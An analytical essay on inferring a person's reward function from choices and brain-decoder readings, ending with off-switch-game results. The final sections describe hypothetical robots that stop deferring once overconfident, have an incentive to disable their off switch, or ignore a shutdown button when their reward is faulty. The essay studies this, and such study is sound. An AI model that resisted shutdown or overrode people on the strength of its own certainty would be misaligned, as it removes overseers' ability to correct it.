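The lunch buyer's orders can never reveal that the menu is misleading the learner, so any correction has to come from other evidence. Suppose that each day the learner sees the order $x$ and also gets a reading $z$ from a value decoder while the buyer looks at the menu. If $x$ and $z$ are independent given the buyer's reward function, their likelihoods multiply, so their contributions to the log odds add:

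$$\log\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}+\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i\mid R_1)}{p(x_i\mid R_2)}+\sum_i\log\frac{p(z_i\mid R_1)}{p(z_i\mid R_2)}.$$

Each source has its own average daily drift. With enough data, the learner becomes certain of whichever reward function the total drift favours, even if one source's drift favours the other.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, and the hurried buyer's orders shift the expected log odds towards the false one by 0.10 a day. If a sound decoder shifts them towards the true one by 0.15 a day, the net shift is 0.05 a day towards the truth. After 100 days the expected log odds are 5, or about 148 to 1 in favour of the true reward. If the decoder shifts them by only 0.05 a day, the net shift is 0.05 a day towards the false reward, which is favoured by about 148 to 1 after 100 days.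 In this second case, the learner would have done better to ignore the orders, because the decoder alone would eventually have led it to the true reward.

A decoder doesn't have to be very accurate to outweigh the behavioural evidence. Suppose it outputs either A or B, and the learner knows how often the output matches the buyer's real preference. A decoder that is right 58% of the time has a pull of about 0.05, and one that is right 63.5% of the time has about 0.15. Zhang and colleagues' EEG decoder reached about 81%, but that figure measures agreement with people's ratings. Here the decoder has to match their real preferences, which is much harder to check.

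The learner must also assume the right accuracy for the decoder. If the decoder is right 63.5% of the time but the learner assumes 58%, the pull of the brain data falls from 0.15 to 0.09, and the orders outweigh it again.

### A decoder that learned from the same choices

Now suppose researchers train the decoder on the buyer's orders and it learns to predict them perfectly, so its reading always matches the order. A learner that treats the reading as a second, independent choice adds another 0.10 a day to the expected log odds in favour of the false reward. After 100 days, the expected log odds are 20 instead of 10, which corresponds to odds of about 485 million to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1.

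The decoder has added no information. The chance that the false reward is ahead after 100 days is still 82%, as it was with the orders alone, but the learner is now far more confident in whichever reward is ahead.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the learner can ask what the reading adds once it knows the order:

$$P(x,z\mid R)=P(x\mid R)\,P(z\mid x,R).$$

Zhu uses this factorisation to determine when brain data can separate two accounts of the same behaviour. For the copying decoder, the second factor is 1 under both reward functions, so the reading adds nothing to the log odds, as it should. But the learner needs a model of how the reading depends on both the order and the reward. Zhu cites Turner and colleagues' 2013 Bayesian framework for modelling brain and behavioural data together.

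Better labels don't necessarily make the errors independent. Zhu's proof assumes that the noise in the brain measurements is unrelated to the person's actions. Hurry could break that assumption. A rushed buyer might barely look at lunch A, which would make them less likely to order it and would also weaken their brain's response to it. The orders and the decoder's output would then both understate how much the buyer values lunch A, even if the decoder had never been trained on an order.

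Donoso argues that brain recordings contain information that never reaches behaviour. Even if they do, training a decoder to predict choices favours extracting that information only if it improves the predictions. Donoso cites four studies that used reward and error signals from EEG to guide reinforcement-learning systems in robotics, and a 2025 study that used recordings from inside the brain to guide a model in a decision-making task. Better performance on a task would not show that the signals had corrected a bias in people's choices. Researchers would need to test the signals on cases in which they knew that the person had chosen wrongly.

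### Counting one decision many times

Brain recordings also make it easy to overcount evidence, because a device can take many samples during a single decision. Suppose it takes $m$ samples, each equal to 1 if the buyer prefers A and −1 if they prefer B, plus bell-curve noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\bar z$ be the average of the samples. If the learner treats the samples as independent, they contribute log odds in favour of A of

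$$\frac{2m\bar z}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the noise in any two samples has a correlation of $\rho$, the correct contribution is smaller:

$$\frac{2m\bar z}{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}.$$

The learner has therefore multiplied the evidence by $1+(m-1)\rho$. This is the same as using a learning rate $\eta$ above 1, whereas tempering uses a rate below 1. With $m=12$ samples and a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, $\eta$ is 6.5.

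Overcounting gives the decoder too much weight, whichever reward it favours. A sound decoder's pull of 0.05 would be counted as 0.325, enough to outweigh the orders. The learner would reach the right answer, but only because it happened to overcount the better source. If an equally strong decoder favoured the false reward, overcounting would raise the total drift towards that reward from 0.15 to 0.425 a day.

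The learner can give the decoder's output the right weight by estimating the correlation and dividing the decoder's log odds by 6.5. This correction cannot change which answer the decoder favours.

### When the two sources disagree

A decoder that contradicts the orders at least gives the learner a warning. Suppose the learner can infer any reward difference, and the decoder measures the true difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 each day. After 10,000 days, the orders alone imply a difference of −0.20 and the decoder alone implies 1, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Multiplying the likelihoods gives an estimate of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The learner is now more certain than it would be with either source alone, but its estimate differs from each source's by about 30 of that source's standard deviations.

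*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes a way to handle such conflicts. In its example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. At least one of these inferences is wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods can produce nonsense, because every reward function is very improbable according to one source or the other. The paper instead aims for a learner that becomes less certain when its sources conflict.

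Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with the two conflicting reward functions and builds a wider distribution:

1. Draw a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate an agent that pursues the first reward function with probability $b$ on each run, and the second one otherwise.
3. Use maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward function that explains all the runs together.
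4. Repeat to collect many such reward functions.

If a machine follows any reward function from this distribution, the person does at least as well, on average, as they would under the worse of the two original reward functions. This guarantee applies in the environment used for the simulation and to a machine that plans as the method assumes. The guarantee is modest, since the worse of the two may be terrible. The main benefit is that a machine with a wide distribution has a reason to keep its options open and ask the person.

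Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen. One reward function favoured cake, the other toast, and both foods required dough. The desired behaviour was to make the dough and then stop, because the next step would rule out one of the foods. MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely of seven methods to let one reward function overwhelm the other, although they sometimes did nothing. The researchers did not test whether the machine would ask good questions.

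MIRD can also miss sensible compromises. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones, and the options are 9 hours for \$1, 5 hours for \$2, 2 hours for \$6 and 1 hour for \$9. Her words suggest the 1-hour flight and her past choices suggest the 9-hour one, but she might prefer one of the two in between. MIRD doesn't guarantee that its distribution will include reward functions that favour those flights. The variant does, because its distribution also includes reward functions that take some of their weights from one source and some from the other. However, the variant can remain uncertain about behaviour on which both sources agree.

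If the decoder's pull is 0.15, adding the log odds leads the lunch learner to the true reward, so widening the distribution would be a mistake. If the pull is 0.05, adding them leads to the false reward, so widening would help. The learner can't tell which case it is in, so widening and then asking is the better policy if asking takes little effort.

But none of this helps with the copying decoder. Its readings and the orders both favour B, so MIRD would too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on agreement between two sources causes trouble when both favour something undesirable.

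### What a guarantee would require

For brain data to correct behaviour reliably, four things would have to be true:

1. The decoder's labels do not come from the behaviour it is supposed to correct.
2. Given the person's true reward function, the decoder's errors are independent of the errors in their choices.
3. The decoder's error stays below a known limit in new situations.
4. Reward functions that differ substantially produce signals that differ measurably.

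The third and fourth conditions together limit the error in the inferred reward function. Let $h(R)$ be the signal that a person with reward function $R$ should produce, and suppose that reward functions more than $\varepsilon$ apart always give signals more than $\delta$ apart. Skalse and Abate require a similar separation between policies. If the recording is within $\delta/2$ of $h(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function, the learner can choose the reward function whose predicted signal is closest to the recording. That prediction is also within $\delta/2$ of the recording, so it is within $\delta$ of $h(R^*)$, and the chosen reward function is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$.

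This argument assumes that the learner knows $h$. If signals vary smoothly with reward, the argument also fails when two options have nearly equal reward, as it does for choices, so a guarantee would have to exclude very weak preferences.

Existing experiments only partly meet these conditions. Kim and colleagues' EEG labels meet the first, although they concern a robot's errors rather than values. Rouse and colleagues' labels fail it because they were the monkeys' own choices. Kim and colleagues' decoder worked on people whose data it had not seen, which is some evidence for the third condition. However, everyone did the same task, and a good result on twelve people doesn't limit how large the error could be for other people or tasks. On the fourth condition, Rouse and colleagues' decoder contained information about value, but this doesn't show how small a difference in value the signals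 could reveal.

The second condition matters most here, and researchers could test it by having participants choose between symbols that have been assigned different amounts of money. The researchers would train the decoder on unhurried trials, with the payoffs as labels. They would then rush the participants and put the less valuable symbol first, so that people often chose it by mistake.

Suppose people choose correctly on 450 of 1,000 rushed trials. If the decoder identifies the better symbol 64% of the time after both correct and incorrect choices, its errors are unrelated to people's errors. If it is right after 85% of correct choices but only 30% of incorrect ones, it mostly picks the symbol the person chose. Its overall accuracy would still be 55%, better than chance, so reporting only that figure would hide the problem. With this many trials, chance alone would rarely produce a gap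 of more than about 6 percentage points between the decoder's accuracy after correct choices and its accuracy after incorrect ones.

The same set-up could test the other conditions. Researchers could change the symbols, the layout and the source of the bias, and report the decoder's worst result as well as its average. They could also shrink the difference in payoff until the decoder could no longer detect it. Success with money, whose value researchers can set, would still not show that the decoder works for the things whose value they want to discover.

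### Why false certainty makes a machine harder to stop

A machine that is wrong but unsure has a reason to let people intervene. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make this precise. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, compared with 0 if the robot is switched off. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, the robot's gain from waiting is

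$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

A perfectly rational person allows the action only when it is good for them. Waiting then never makes the expected outcome worse, and it makes it strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. With a fallible person, waiting has a cost, because they may stop a good action or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, it gains from waiting exactly when

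$$s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]>|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and a correction means they overrule the robot's best guess. As data accumulate, $s^2$ shrinks towards 0 while the right-hand side generally doesn't, so the robot eventually stops waiting. Similarly, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

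Suppose the robot is about to order lunch B, and the buyer gets A if they stop it. The learner that can infer any reward difference typically estimates that B is better by 0.20, with a variance of about $4/n$ after $n$ orders. If it assumes the buyer will answer with $\beta=1$, it stops gaining from waiting for that answer after about ten orders. If it also counts a copying decoder as independent evidence, the variance it calculates halves, and it stops gaining after about five.

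*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. In a simple case, the action is worth either 1 or −1, the robot believes with probability $p$ that it is worth 1, and the person answers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$. Acting immediately is worth $2p-1$ on average, and waiting for the person's answer is worth $p-\varepsilon$. The robot therefore acts without asking when $p$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ and switches itself off without asking when $p$ is below $\varepsilon$.

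The table applies this to the learner with two possible reward functions, assuming the buyer would answer a direct question correctly 95% of the time. The middle column shows how many days of observation are needed before the expected log odds reach the point where the robot would no longer ask.

| Evidence besides the orders | Days until it stops asking | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | Orders B |
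| Decoder that copies the orders | 15 | Orders B |
| Sound decoder with a pull of 0.05 | 59 | Orders B |
| Sound decoder with a pull of 0.15 | 59 | Leaves the buyer with A |

Once the robot is nearly certain that B is better, it calculates that asking would leave the buyer about 0.05 worse off, because they might stop a good order by mistake. The buyer actually prefers A, so asking would leave them 0.95 better off on average.

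Certainty is sometimes appropriate. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with too little confidence will be of little use. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. A machine does worse if it is less sure than the evidence warrants, but also if it becomes too sure by counting the same evidence twice.

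A good decoder could also weaken a robot's reason to ask people what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot can learn what a person wants only from that person's decision. They acknowledge that with another source of information, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. A LessWrong page on *updated deference* makes the related objection that once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

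*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for cases where the person and the machine have different information. If the person's information adds nothing to the machine's, there is an optimal policy in which the machine never waits for them. A machine would reason the same way if it believed its decoder had already captured everything the buyer could tell it. But if the decoder has only copied the orders, the buyer's objection is the information the machine lacks.

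In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more, so they recommended a richer model when in doubt. They also proved that, with a correct model, the best learning robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. The argument for letting a machine overrule people therefore depends on the accuracy of its model.

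*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a shutdown order fails for this reason. There is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's reward function. In half of those cases, the machine rates a disastrous action as good, and the person loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected outcome, while the most the person can gain in any case is 2. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty machine assigns a higher expected reward to ignoring it.

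Carey then considers a machine programmed to obey the shutdown order whatever it has inferred. This raises the expected outcome to 0.9 if the person gives the right instructions, but the protection fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on the accuracy of the machine's entire model of people.
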